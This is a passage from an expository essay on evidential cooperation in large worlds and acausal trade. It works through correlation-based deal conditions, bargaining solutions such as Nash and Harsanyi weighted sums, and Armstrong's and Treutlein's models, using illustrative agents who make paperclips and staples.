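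For groups of any large size, let *n*₁ be the number of paperclip makers and *n*₂ the number of staple makers. Let *c*₁₁ be the correlation among paperclip makers and *c*₂₂ the correlation among staple makers. Alice gains if *n*₂ × *c*₁₂ × *g*₁ > *n*₁ × *c*₁₁ × *L*₁, and Bob gains if *n*₁ × *c*₂₁ × *g*₂ > *n*₂ × *c*₂₂ × *L*₂. If one side can scale its contribution, the same steps as before give the condition

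(*c*₁₂/*c*₁₁) × (*c*₂₁/*c*₂₂) × (*g*₂/*L*₁) × (*g*₁/*L*₂) > 1

For the paperclip and staple makers, this is (0.1/0.2) × (0.1/0.2) × 6 × 1 = 1.5.

The group condition differs from the first condition only in dividing each correlation across the groups by one within a group. When Alice considers Bob alone, she is certain to lose what she gives up, but his help is only 10 percentage points more likely if she gives it up. When she considers the groups, nearly all of the loss comes from other paperclip makers, who are only 20 percentage points more likely to give anything up if she does. Her choice therefore has an uncertain effect on both losses and gains, and whether the deal is worthwhile depends on how the two effects compare. The condition for two agents is a special case of the group condition, with an internal correlation of 1 because Alice is sure to do what she decides.

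Oddly, this means that, with everything else fixed, an agent has more to gain from a deal if the agents who share her values decide less like she does. If all paperclip makers were exact copies of one another, and all staple makers were too, the result would fall back to 0.06 however many of them there were. If the correlation within each group were only 0.1, the result would be 6.

Large numbers of agents therefore help less than Oesterheld's billion weakly correlated agents might suggest. They make up for what Alice herself gives up, but not for what agents with her values give up, because that loss grows in proportion too. Lowering every correlation by the same factor doesn't change the group condition, though it can make her own sacrifice matter again. If the correlations were a thousandth as strong, Alice would still expect to gain 250 − 200 − 1 = 49 paperclips at a *k* of 2.5. If they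 were a hundred-thousandth as strong, she would expect 2.5 − 2 − 1 = −0.5 and should refuse.

Alice can't simply pick which of the two calculations to use. If there are a million paperclip makers who reason somewhat as she does, her decision to deal with "just Bob" is evidence that some of them will make deals with other staple makers. Calculating as if only two agents existed would ignore most of the evidence her decision gives her about the number of paperclips. The first condition applies when there are only two agents, or when she has the kind of detailed model of one counterpart that acausal traders use.

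### What happens to the group sizes

Group sizes don't affect whether a deal exists, because the terms can adjust to them. If there are ten staple makers for every paperclip maker, Alice gains when *k* is above 0.2 and Bob gains when *k* is below 0.3. Each staple maker has to contribute only a tenth as much as before, but a deal exists in the same circumstances. Group sizes can still affect the best contribution and how much each side gains.

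The cancellation also assumes that the groups are large. In a small group, Alice's own sacrifice is a noticeable part of the total. Finnveden suggests handling this by counting her among the paperclip makers when averaging their correlation with her, and her correlation with herself is 1. In a group of *n*, the average is then (0.2 × (*n* − 1) + 1)/*n*. With two groups of equal size, the results are:

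| Agents in each group | Average internal correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| 18 | 0.244 | 1.004 |
| 100 | 0.208 | 1.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2000008 | 1.50 |

A deal first becomes possible with 18 agents in each group. Beyond a few hundred, adding more makes very little difference.

The sizes cancel only if the two sides also agree about how common each of them is. If they disagree, we have to multiply the result by the paperclip makers' estimate of the number of staple makers per paperclip maker, and divide it by the staple makers' estimate of the same number. Suppose each side thinks its own kind is 25% more common than the other. The paperclip makers' estimate is then 0.8 and the staple makers' is 1.25, so the result falls from 1.5 to 0.96. Alice would need *k* to be above 2.5 and Bob would need it below 2.4, so no value of *k* would work for both.

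A disagreement this small could easily arise if agents treat their own existence as evidence, as in Armstrong's example. Disagreement about numbers also explains why the deal between reducers of suffering and art lovers failed in the previous section. Each side could do 3 units of good for every unit it gave up, so the product of their leverages was 9. But reducers of suffering thought there was one art lover for each of them, while art lovers thought there were nine. Dividing the product of the leverages by this ninefold disagreement gives 1, so no terms could leave both sides better off.

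Finnveden's calculation also assumes that all paperclip makers are in the same situation as Alice, with the same options and the same beliefs about how correlated everyone is, and that all staple makers are in the same situation as Bob. Everyone must know this, and know that the others know it, so that they can calculate the same terms. At least one side must be able to scale its contribution up or down without changing how much good each unit does. Finnveden is optimistic that a fair amount of variation and uncertainty wouldn't ruin the deal, but he expects them to make fair terms harder to find.

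The assumption about scaling can fail when one group is much rarer. With a thousand paperclip makers for every staple maker, each staple maker would have to give up between 2,000 and 3,000 staples for every paperclip that each paperclip maker gives up. If no staple maker has that much to give, the paperclip makers can offer less, perhaps a thousandth of a paperclip each. A deal is still possible, but it hardly changes what the paperclip makers do.

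### If agents correlate mostly with those who share their values

The paperclip and staple makers can make a deal because the correlation between the groups is half as strong as the correlation within them. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that the gap is probably much wider. He sketches a model of decision-making on which agents are plausibly far more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He takes this as a reason to doubt that ECL should guide what humans and early AI systems do, and probably advanced ones too. In a later note, he writes that he thinks the post "basically holds up", subject to the disclaimers he attached to it.

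His claim concerns exactly the ratios that the group condition uses. If the ratio of cross-group to within-group correlation is *r* on both sides, the condition becomes *r*² × 6 > 1 for the paperclip and staple makers, so *r* has to exceed about 0.41. With an internal correlation of 0.2, a cross-group correlation of 0.1 allows a deal, but one of 0.08 gives 0.96 and doesn't. Because both sides' ratios enter the product, the leverage they need rises steeply as *r* falls:

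| Ratio on each side (*r*) | The two leverages must multiply to more than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 |

At a ratio of 0.1, agents on each side would typically have to do the other side ten units of good for every unit they gave up. Some opportunities are that good, particularly the first small ones, but an agent couldn't expect to find them everywhere.

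The two ratios don't have to be equal, because only their product matters. Finnveden considers someone who follows evidential decision theory and thinks that hardly any humans do but that many future AI systems will. She might be more correlated with the average AI system than with the average human. Suppose her correlation is 0.04 with the AI system and 0.01 with the human, which gives a ratio of 4. But the AI systems would also doubt that they had much influence on humans. If their correlation is 0.01 with humans and 0.05 with one another, their ratio is 0.2, and the product of the two ratios is 0.8. Finnveden is fairly convinced that this product is below 1 in all reasonable situations, though he hasn't worked out what the agents would have to believe to guarantee it. He therefore agrees with DiGiovanni about the direction of the effect but disagrees about its size.

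Jim Buhler gives a more detailed reason to expect a large effect in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*. He accepts that people should in theory cooperate with agents whose decisions are linked to theirs. But he thinks this would rarely change what they ought to do, because those agents will mostly either share their values or have values nobody can predict. Buhler wrote the piece in June 2023 and warns that it may not reflect his current views. He also considers it superseded by DiGiovanni's post, which he thinks makes the same case better.

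He argues that two agents' choices are linked only if they share a way of deciding, and also process information similarly enough, and have seen similar enough evidence, to reach the same beliefs about whether their choices are linked. When two agents meet these conditions, he thinks the most likely explanation is a shared origin, such as similar genes, experiences or mental architecture. He compares this with biology, where two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually have a common ancestor, even though unrelated species sometimes evolve similar features. An origin that shapes how an agent decides will also shape what it values, so the agents most closely linked to Alice should tend to want what she wants.

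To support this, Buhler imagines Alice playing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma after lunch. Her opponent could be herself as she was before lunch, or a randomly chosen cooperator from elsewhere in the universe who has no common origin with her. He expects everyone to agree that her earlier self is more likely to be linked to her.

That seems right, but it compares a near-copy with a stranger, while the group condition uses an average over everyone who shares Alice's values, some of whom may also be strangers. Suppose her correlation is 0.9 with near-copies and 0.1 with everyone else, whatever their values, and the same is true of Bob. If their leverages multiply to 6, they can still make a deal as long as near-copies make up less than about 18% of the agents who share their values. Buhler's argument is therefore stronger for some values than for others. Agents with many different origins might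 want less suffering, so there may be few near-copies of any one agent among those who share that goal. Someone who cares mainly about preserving one human culture's traditions probably shares that goal almost only with agents whose history is very similar to hers.

Buhler also argues that links between decisions are fragile. Alice's conclusions might depend on her mood or on who told her about an argument, so even a slightly different version of her might decide differently. But this lowers her correlation with agents who share her values as well as with those who don't. If it lowers both by the same proportion, the group condition doesn't change. The fragility counts against a deal only if it weakens links between agents with different values more than links between agents with the same values.

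It does more damage to Alice's ability to learn what her partners want. Buhler denies that we can treat her partners' values as typical of a larger set, a possibility raised in the FAQ on ECL. Even partners whose values differ from Alice's must have come to decide in a way that links them to her, and he would be very surprised if agents were equally likely to do so whatever their values. She could try to simulate how such agents develop, but he thinks accurate simulations would take more resources than the deal could return. If each side wastes half its effort on wrong guesses, each leverage halves, and the result for the paperclip and staple makers falls from 1.5 to 0.375.

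In a footnote, Buhler concedes that the gains might still be fairly large if there were enormously or infinitely many linked agents, even if almost all of them shared Alice's values. To apply Finnveden's group condition to that case, suppose, as Buhler does for simplicity, that two agents' decisions are either linked or not, and that everyone in Alice's cluster is linked to everyone else in it. Let the cluster contain a million paperclip makers and 10,000 staple makers. If we count only these agents, all the correlations are equal and cancel, so the result is 6 and a deal exists. For every staple each staple maker gives up, each paperclip maker should give up between 1/600 and 1/100 of a paperclip. The deal could matter a lot to the staple makers, but it would barely change what Alice does, which supports Buhler's practical conclusion. Making both groups a thousand times larger would increase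 the total gain without changing these terms.

### How defenders of ECL reply

The main reply is that agents with different values can be very similar in the decision that matters. In their FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Nguyen and Aldred (2024) propose that this decision is whether to commit, from now on, to doing one's best for the combined values of everyone who cooperates in this way. They think that many kinds of agents would naturally consider this commitment, that agents can make it, and that all of them are in reasonably similar situations when they decide whether to. If so, paperclip and staple makers have nearly the same reasons to make the commitment, and the ratios could be close to 1 even though the two groups go on to do very different things.

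This reply is similar to Finnveden's hope that agents can converge on one abstract algorithm, but it emphasises the moment of commitment more. A commenter on the FAQ doubts that such a commitment would work. Suppose Alice intends today to help other values, and later has a chance to do so at the expense of her own. Her later choice is most directly evidence about agents making similar choices in similar circumstances, and may be no evidence about whether others made the original commitment. She could make herself more likely to follow through, for instance by spending time among people with different values. But the more specific such a measure is to her life, the fewer distant agents face the same decision, and the measure may fall well short of the commitment she wanted to make.

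The commenter's doubt is strongest for agents who can't bind themselves, and humans mostly can't. An agent that could reliably fix its own future conduct would be closer to making the single decision that Nguyen and Aldred describe. Even then, its values could influence whether the argument for committing persuades it. Agents with popular values might expect to gain more from a general compromise than agents with rare values, and their decisions would then correlate more with those of agents who share their values.

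Nguyen and Aldred allow that agents who engage in ECL may fall into several clusters according to how they make decisions, with little or no correlation between agents in different clusters. This does little harm if each cluster contains agents with a wide range of values, since Alice can deal with the staple makers in her own, but it would rule out most deals if the agents in each cluster had nearly the same values. Nguyen and Aldred also mention unpublished work arguing that the differences between agents' options are severe enough to make ECL irrelevant, though their own best guess is that these differences only reduce its value.

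Gloor suggests that even weakly correlated groups could make deals if agents with different values look for a shared priority that each considers good, though not the best by its own standards. Several groups might work on one such priority, others on another, and some on both.

A shared priority raises each agent's leverage by reducing what that agent gives up. Suppose the paperclip makers found a way to make six staples by giving up only a tenth of a paperclip, which would raise their leverage from 6 to 60. Even if both ratios were only 0.25, the result would be 0.25 × 0.25 × 60 = 3.75, and a deal would exist. So DiGiovanni's objection rules out deals that require a large sacrifice for a modest benefit, but leaves room for shared projects and help that requires little sacrifice. Gloor himself warns that people may get the details wrong and end up worse off than if they hadn't tried.

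Defenders also disagree with DiGiovanni and Buhler about how much is at stake. Oesterheld told Nguyen and Aldred that, by his own values, he considers acting on ECL roughly as valuable as a 1.5- to 5-fold increase in the resources held by him and the strongly correlated agents who share his values. This is a personal estimate given in conversation, and it depends heavily on the ratios. Suppose Alice followed the deal at a *k* of 2.5 because she took the cross-group correlation to be 0.1, but she had better reason to put it at 0.02. She should then have expected to gain 50,000 paperclips and lose 200,000.

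## Working out how much to give as the covered class grows or shrinks

In most of the deals so far, each unit of help required the same sacrifice. If each unit instead requires a larger sacrifice than the last, an agent has a best amount to give, which depends on how likely her counterparts are to exist and to give something back.

### Agents in separate rooms

Armstrong imagines rooms that may each contain one agent. An agent acts only in her own room and never meets the others. She may not know how many rooms there are, who is in them or what they want. She can give up some of her own utility to raise someone else's. Armstrong counts a deal as fair if both sides gain equally, each measured in its own units.

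Suppose Alice and Bob are in separate rooms. Helping Bob is easy at first and then gets harder. Once Alice has raised his utility by *x*, she loses *x* units of her own for each further unit he gains. Raising his utility by *h* in total therefore lowers hers by *h*²/2. The same is true for Bob when he helps Alice.

If both certainly exist and both give *h*, each gains *h* − *h*²/2, which is largest when *h* is 1. Each then receives 1, loses 1/2 by giving, and ends up 1/2 better off. Beyond that point, the giver would lose more from any extra help than the receiver would gain.

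Now suppose each believes that the other exists with probability *q*. If both would give *h*, each expects a net gain of *qh* − *h*²/2, which is largest when *h* equals *q*. Each then loses *q*²/2 by giving *q* and expects *q* × *q* in return, so the expected net gain is *q*²/2.

| Chance that the other exists (*q*) | Help each gives | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
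| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

Halving *q* cuts the gain to a quarter, because Bob is half as likely to be there and gives half as much if he is. This is Armstrong's double decrease. The agents are right to give less. If both kept giving 1 when *q* was 0.5, each would lose 0.5 for an expected return of 0.5 and gain nothing.

*q* also has to account for the possibility that Bob exists but wants something else, defects, or has an idea of a fair deal that is incompatible with Alice's. If she thinks there are independent 80% chances that he exists, that he has the right values and that he will go through with the deal, *q* is about 0.51 and the gain falls from 0.5 to 0.13. Imperfect correlation has a similar effect. If following the deal raises each one's probability that the other follows it by only *c*, the best contribution is *cq*, and each gains *c*²*q*²/2 compared with refusing.

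If helping one partner doesn't affect how hard it is to help the others, Alice expects to gain *nq*²/2 from *n* possible partners who each have the same probability *q* of existing as Bob. Ten partners with a 50% chance of existing are worth 1.25 to her, while five who certainly exist are worth 2.5, although she expects five partners in both cases. If everyone knows which partners are missing, their loss causes no double decrease, because the remaining partners give as much as before. But if one act can help several partners at once, each partner makes it easier to help the rest, so a smaller group gives less to each member.

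### What telling the types apart is worth

Suppose Alice has ten possible partners, each of a different type. Five types exist with probability 0.9 and five with probability 0.1. Beliefs are mirrored, so each type thinks Alice exactly as likely to exist as she thinks it. If everyone knows which types are which, she gives 0.9 to each of the likely ones and 0.1 to each of the unlikely ones, and expects to gain

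5 × 0.9²/2 + 5 × 0.1²/2 = 2.025 + 0.025 = 2.05.

If nobody can tell the types apart, everyone uses the average probability of 0.5, and she expects to gain only 10 × 0.5²/2 = 1.25. Telling the types apart raises her expected gain by 64% with the same number of partners.

Nearly all of the gain comes from the likely types. Alice could drop the other five and still expect 2.025, but she does slightly better by giving each of them a little. When she loses almost nothing by giving the first bit of help, she only has to decide how much to give each type, not whether to cover it.

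Sorting adds more when the probabilities are further apart. The extra gain is *n*/2 times their variance, so here it is 5 × 0.16 = 0.8. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, sorting would add only 0.05, and Alice might reasonably not bother.

The calculation also depends on each side being equally confident that the other exists. Suppose Alice is 90% sure that a type exists, but that type thinks there is only a 10% chance that she does. If each gives in proportion to its own estimate, she gives 0.9, loses 0.405 by doing so, and expects 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in return.

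### Three widths of class

How Alice should weigh Bob's utility against her own depends on whom the deal covers. *Acausal trade* compares three possibilities. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be Alice's and Bob's utilities, *q*₁ the probability that Alice exists, *q*₂ the probability that Bob does, and *q*₁₂ the probability that both do.

The widest class contains all possible agents. Armstrong pictures them as "waiting souls" who negotiate before anyone knows who will exist. He has them weight each utility by its holder's probability of existing. With equal weights, they would do as much for an agent who almost certainly won't exist as for one who certainly will, but nothing for one who can't. For Alice and Bob, the weighted sum to maximise is *q*₁*u*₁ + *q*₂*u*₂, so Alice helps Bob until one more unit of utility for him would take *q*₂/*q*₁ units of hers. That ratio is 1 if they are equally likely to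 exist, however unlikely both are.

A narrower class contains only agents who actually exist, so each agent's utility counts only if that agent exists. Alice knows she exists, so she gives her own utility full weight. She weights Bob's by the probability that he exists given that she does, which is *q*₁₂/*q*₁. If their existence is independent, this is just *q*₂, and the result is the same as in the rooms example. If a coin toss decides which of the two exists, *q*₁₂ is 0 and she gives him nothing, although a deal among all possible agents would have her give 1.

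The narrowest class contains only agents who gain by joining. They have no weights of their own and refuse any deal that would leave them worse off.

| Covered class | Alice stops when her marginal cost reaches | If chances are equal and independent | Her expected gain once she exists | Double decrease? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All possible agents | *q*₂/*q*₁ | 1 | *q* − 1/2 | No |
| Agents who exist | *q*₁₂/*q*₁ | *q* | *q*²/2 | Yes |
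| Agents who gain by joining | Any point that leaves both better off | *q*, if they split the gains equally | *q*²/2 | Yes, and agents who would lose drop out |

The last two classes differ when one agent is much less likely to exist than the other. Suppose Alice exists with probability 0.9 and Bob, independently, with probability 0.3. In a deal that covers agents who exist, Alice gives 0.3 and Bob gives 0.9. She expects 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.045 = 0.225, while he expects 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.405 = −0.135. With these costs, the less likely agent loses whenever he is less than half as likely to exist as the other. If Bob insists on gaining, he refuses the deal, and Alice loses her expected gain of 0.225. This is why Armstrong says that agents who insist on gaining make any double decrease worse.

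He also considers a version of the deal among existing agents that weights each agent's utility by its probability of existing, which favours those most likely to exist. Alice would give Bob 0.1 and Bob would give her 2.7, so Bob would have even more reason to stay out.

Alice and Bob can still find a deal that suits them both. If she gives 0.3 and he gives 0.5, she expects 0.105 and he expects 0.145. But many other pairs of amounts would also leave both better off, and they can't discuss which to choose.

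### Deals with merely possible agents

A deal among all possible agents avoids the double decrease. Before anyone knows who will exist, the expected gain for each utility is *q* × 1 − *q* × 1/2 = *q*/2, so halving *q* only halves the gain. But an agent who turns out to exist has an expected gain of *q* − 1/2, which is a loss if *q* is below one half.

The coin toss that creates either Alice or Bob is an extreme case. Each would give up 0.5 to benefit the other's values by 1. Before the toss, the expected gain for each set of values is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But if the toss creates Alice, she loses 0.5 and gets nothing in return, because Bob doesn't exist.

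Armstrong argues that such a deal never profits anyone who exists, and that the usual case against causal decision theory doesn't support making one. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it predicts that the player will leave a smaller prize behind. A causal reasoner who expects to face this problem has a selfish reason to change how she decides, if she can do so before the prediction. Alice never gets that chance, because she already exists by the time she can change anything. Armstrong therefore compares the deal to insurance against never existing, which always comes too late.

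He takes the same view of an agent who first hears of the $10,000 coin toss when the predictor tells her it came up tails. Had she thought of it earlier, she would have profited from becoming someone who pays the $100. But she was lucky not to have committed herself, and has no reason to commit herself now. In another version, the payment depends on whether 17 × 19 is 323. An agent who is briefly unsure could commit herself to paying before working it out, but Armstrong thinks she should obviously just check.

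He allows some exceptions:

- Someone might simulate both agents before either exists. The simulated Alice would profit from agreeing to the deal, though the real one wouldn't. If Alice can't tell which she is, agreeing may be worth it.
- A large network of agents might be committed to the deal and to enforcing it, in which case joining could pay.
- All possible worlds might be real, and Alice might care about what happens in them. Bob then exists after all, and she can make an ordinary acausal deal with him. Armstrong sees no philosophical difference between another world and a disconnected part of our own.

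A defender of updatelessness would reply that Alice should follow the policy that was best on the probabilities before the toss, and that policy was worth 0.25 to her values. On this view, learning that she exists is no different in principle from learning that a coin came up tails. Perhaps the prospect of profit could never have persuaded her, but an agent who already decides this way doesn't need persuading.

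We can also separate Alice from her way of deciding, which may be older than she is. If someone predicted what she would do before deciding whether to create her, her policy could have affected whether she came to exist. The deal is then less obviously too late, but this requires a prediction, and nobody makes one in the coin toss.

Armstrong and the defender of updatelessness can agree on all the numbers and still disagree about whether Alice should judge her policy before or after learning that she exists. The updateless view requires more of her, though, because she and Bob have to use the same prior probabilities, although neither existed to hold them, and she has to decide how much effort to spend excluding logically impossible agents.

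The choice matters less if the universe is vast. Any type with a reasonable chance of arising in a given region almost certainly exists somewhere, so *q* is close to 1 and most of the possible agents are real. Alice is then mainly uncertain about how common each type is.

### A bargaining model with types

Treutlein builds this uncertainty into his model. There are *n* players, each representing a civilisation in its own region. Each player receives a type at random from a prior distribution that everyone knows. On learning her own type *t*, a player updates her beliefs about the others, and p(*t*′ | *t*) is the probability she then gives to any other player being of type *t*′. If every type follows a rule that assigns it an action, a player of type *t* expects

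*u*(*t*, *t*) + (*n* − 1) × Σ p(*t*′ | *t*) × *u*(*t*′, *t*),

where the sum runs over all types and *u*(*t*′, *t*) is what a player of type *t*′ adds to the values of type *t*. The first part is what she does for herself, which hardly matters when *n* is large.

The same formula also works when some players would never cooperate. Treutlein divides each type into players who reason in the relevant way and players who don't. With enough players, the overall share of cooperators doesn't matter, but differences in that share between types do. Suppose Alice thinks half of the other players are paperclip makers like her and half are staple makers, and that 20% of the paperclip makers but only 5% of the staple makers reason as she does. She should then calculate as if staple makers made up 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20) = 20% of the players.

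In the usual analysis of games, players choose independently, and each type in this model would pursue its own values. To represent an acausal deal, Treutlein uses joint distributions, which give a probability to every combination of the players' actions. These probabilities describe what the players believe, not actions chosen at random. Alice can use such a distribution to work out what the others will probably do if she cooperates and if she doesn't.

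He then looks for dependency equilibria, a concept he takes from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. A joint distribution is a dependency equilibrium if, for each player, the expected utility conditional on any action she might take is at least as high as the expected utility conditional on any alternative. Conditional probabilities are undefined for actions with zero probability, so the definition gives every action some probability and then lets the probabilities of the unused ones shrink to zero.

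In one of his examples, two types are equally common. Each player can take a generous action, worth 2 to each type, or a selfish one, worth 3 to her own type and nothing to the other. Suppose everyone makes the same choice. With one other player, generosity is worth 2 + 2 = 4 and selfishness is worth 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5, so generosity isn't an equilibrium even though the correlation is perfect. With ten others, generosity is worth 2 + 20 = 22 and selfishness is worth 3 + 15 = 18, so generosity is an equilibrium.

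Unfortunately, many arrangements pass this test. Treutlein extends a theorem of Spohn's to show that any arrangement is a dependency equilibrium if it leaves every type at least as well off as when all of them pursue their own values. The proof has the players believe that if any of them departed from the arrangement, the others would all be pursuing their own values. In the game where Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5 and Bob can send her any amount, suppose each is sure that the other will keep to the agreed terms only if they do so themselves. Then every payment from Bob between $1 and $5 is an equilibrium. The concept can therefore show that a deal is supported by some consistent set of beliefs, but not which of those beliefs Alice should hold.

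It also assumes that all players share the same beliefs about what each type will do. Treutlein considers this assumption too strong unless something aligns their beliefs, such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation.

### Choosing the terms

The players need a way to pick one arrangement without talking. Treutlein thinks they might converge on a well-known solution to bargaining problems, because other agents are also likely to find a simple rule with plausible principles behind it. He favours the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains. It leaves nobody worse off, wastes no possible gains, treats players alike and doesn't depend on the units in which they measure utility. It also stays the same if options that weren't chosen are removed. It is the only solution that satisfies all these principles, and some models of players making alternating offers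 lead to the same result.

One of his examples uses Armstrong's assumption that each further gain in utility takes more resources, but only for Bob's values. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit spent on Alice's values is worth 1 to her, whoever spends it. Raising Bob's utility by *x* takes *x*²/2 units, counted separately for Alice's spending and Bob's. If they ignore each other, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10 (about 3.16). Under the Nash solution, Alice spends about 1.85 of her units on Bob's values, and Bob spends about 3.15 of his on hers. Alice then gets 11.31 and Bob gets 3.84.

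The rule must also handle players who share the same values. Suppose two players want the same thing, a third wants something else, and they have one unit of extra utility to divide. The Nash solution gives two-thirds of it to the shared goal. A rival rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each player the same fraction of the most she could have gained, so the shared goal gets only half. Treutlein thinks this is wrong, since the two players would have received a third each if their goals had been separate. When players are uncertain about types, he follows a version of the Nash solution that weights each type's gain by its prior probability, so players can't change the terms by splitting one type into two identical ones.

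The solution depends heavily on the disagreement point, which is the outcome each party expects if no deal is made. Suppose Bob would spend one unit on Alice's values out of goodwill even without a deal, which would leave her with 11 and him with 2.83. With this disagreement point, the Nash solution has Alice spend only about 1.48 units on Bob's values. He ends up with 3.44 instead of 3.84 because he would have been generous anyway.

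Treutlein's natural starting point for measuring gains is what would happen if each type pursued its own values, as players do when their choices are unconnected. The main alternative measures gains from what each player would threaten to do, as in the game with the spiteful option. It assumes that players can commit to acts they wouldn't otherwise choose, which humans often can't do credibly. But Treutlein isn't satisfied with the natural starting point either, because it can lead to a deal that some players would rather leave to form a smaller one. He regards the choice of starting point as an open question.

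### How quickly the gains shrink

Armstrong's double decrease comes from the way his costs rise. To test how far it generalises, Treutlein considers two equally powerful types that use the Nash solution. Each thinks another player is of its own type with probability *p* and of the other type with probability 1 − *p*.

In his first case, utility is the square root of the resources spent. A player with one unit gives the other type a fraction (1 − *p*)²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²) of it, which is 50% when *p* is 0.5 and 10% when *p* is 0.75.

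In his second case, utility is the logarithm of the resources spent, and a player gives the other type a share of 1 − *p*. The table uses his formulas to show how much each type expects to gain, compared with having no deal:

| Chance that another player is of the other type | Square root | Logarithm, 100 units each | Logarithm, a billion units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
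| 10% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

The gains shrink much less in the logarithmic case, especially when the players are rich. A player with a billion units who gives half of them away loses only about 3% of the utility she could have produced for herself. Treutlein connects this with "Paretotopia", Eric Drexler's name for a situation in which getting any gains from trade matters far more than getting a larger share of them. But with 100 units each, the players don't trade if they think the other type makes up less than 1% of the population, whereas in the square-root case some small trade is always worth making.

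So Alice can't use the probabilities alone to work out how much to give. Two agents with the same beliefs about their counterparts should give very different amounts if one reaches diminishing returns much sooner than the other.

The table also combines rarity with disagreement, since each type believes the other is rarer. A rare type does much better when everyone agrees that it is rare. Suppose all players think that three-quarters of the population belong to one type and a quarter to the other. In the square-root case, the common type's utility rises from 0.75 to 0.92 (about 23%) and the rare type's from 0.25 to 0.39 (about 56%). Both gains are far above the 5.4% that each type gets when each thinks the other makes up a quarter. This fits Finnveden's finding that group sizes cancel as long as both sides agree about them.

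All these results assume the common prior. Treutlein warns that without it, the gains could shrink further or the whole analysis could break down.

### One weighted sum for everyone

Oesterheld suggests a seemingly simpler rule. All superrational cooperators should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, with weights chosen so that everyone gains equally if everyone adopts the rule. Alice would work out the sum once and then do whatever increased it most in her own region, so she wouldn't have to bargain with each type separately.

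A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi provides a good argument for using a sum. If a compromise must rank one option at least as high as another whenever all parties like it at least as much, it has to maximise some weighted sum of their utilities. Treutlein adds that if contributions from different regions add up and options vary smoothly, the parties must all use the same set of weights, or they will waste some of the possible gains.

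The example with 10 and 5 units shows why. The Nash solution is the same as having both players maximise Alice's utility plus about 1.92 times Bob's, so each puts 1.85 units into Bob's values. Suppose Alice uses the weight of 1.92 but Bob weights the two utilities equally and so puts only 0.5 units into his own values. Bob's utility is then 2.92 and Alice's is 12.65. If each had put 1.07 units into Bob's values, he would have been just as well off and Alice would have had 12.87.

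Every efficient deal corresponds to some set of weights, so Oesterheld and Treutlein differ mainly about how to find them. If Alice and Bob weighted their utilities equally, Bob would end up with 2, less than the 3.16 he could have had without a deal. Weights that give them equal gains would leave each 0.89 better off, but which weights do this depends on the units used to measure their utilities. If Bob's units were half as large, equal gains would require Alice to spend about 1.83 units on his values instead of 2.05, while the Nash solution would stay the same.

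Oesterheld suggests making utilities comparable by scaling them to have the same variance. Treutlein objects that this can make a player worse off than having no deal. In his example, the first player can give up 1 to benefit the second by 3. The second player can either pursue her own goal or do something that costs her 1 and the first player 3. Their utilities already have the same variance across the four possible outcomes, so the scaled sum is highest when the first player makes the sacrifice and the second pursues her own goal. The first player loses 1 and gets nothing. Treutlein thinks that a rational player would refuse, and that even an updateless one would need to expect a gain on her prior beliefs. His example counts against using variance, but not against Oesterheld's aim of giving everyone equal gains, which would rule this outcome out.

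A common sum is harder to defend when the parties disagree about how common they are. Take the two types with square-root utilities, each of which thinks that 75% of the others are like itself. Their positions are symmetric, so the obvious impartial sum weights their utilities equally, and every player divides her resources evenly between the two goals. Each type then expects a utility of 0.71, whereas it would have expected 0.75 by pursuing its own goal, so both types lose equally.

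The players can avoid this by maximizing the sum of the types' expected utilities, calculating each type's from its own beliefs. Paperclip makers think most of the others are paperclip makers, so they place a high value on what paperclip makers do for paperclips. Staple makers think few of the others are paperclip makers, so they expect little from what paperclip makers do for staples. The sum is therefore highest when each paperclip maker puts 90% of her resources into paperclips and 10% into staples, and each staple maker does the reverse. Both types then have an expected utility of about 0.79, the same as under the Nash solution.

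## Testing whether unfavourable types can be left out

When 60 of 100 similar agents could repay the reducer of suffering, she did better by helping only those 60. That calculation assumed that excluding the other 40 would not affect who helped her. But the exclusion is part of the rule she follows. If she has a reason to leave some agents out, others who reason as she does will probably act on the same reason and may leave her out.

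She can test an exclusion by imagining that every agent correlated with her applies it from its own position. Suppose she excludes the 40 because they can't repay her. There may also be agents who can help her but whom she can't help, and they would exclude her for the same reason. As before, she gives up 1 unit for each agent she helps, and she expects to gain 1.5 units from each agent who can help her and whose rule covers her.

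| Agents who can help her but whom she can't help | She helps everyone she can | She helps only those who can repay her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | +30 |
| 20 | +20 | +30 |
| 40 | +50 | +30 |
| 100 | +140 | +30 |

Leaving out the 40 saves her 40 units, but she loses 1.5 for each agent who would have helped her for nothing. So leaving them out benefits her only if there are fewer than 27 such agents.

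She can't count her one-way benefactors and beneficiaries, but every one-way relationship has one giver and one receiver, so agents have on average as many of one as of the other. If she is in an average position, she has 40 of each and loses 20 units by excluding the unfavourable types. She gains from excluding them only if she is unusually powerful or unusually hard to help.

### A circle of three

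Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $3, Bob can pay $1 to give Carol $3, and Carol can pay $1 to give Alice $3. If all three pay, each gains $2. Now suppose each helps only people who can repay them directly. Bob can't give Alice anything, so she keeps her dollar. Bob and Carol keep theirs for the same reason, and no one gains anything.

Alice has a reason to pay because Carol may reason as she does. She expects to gain $0.50 if her correlation with Carol is 0.5, as in the two-player game with the same payoffs. Her correlation with Bob, whom she helps, doesn't affect this amount.

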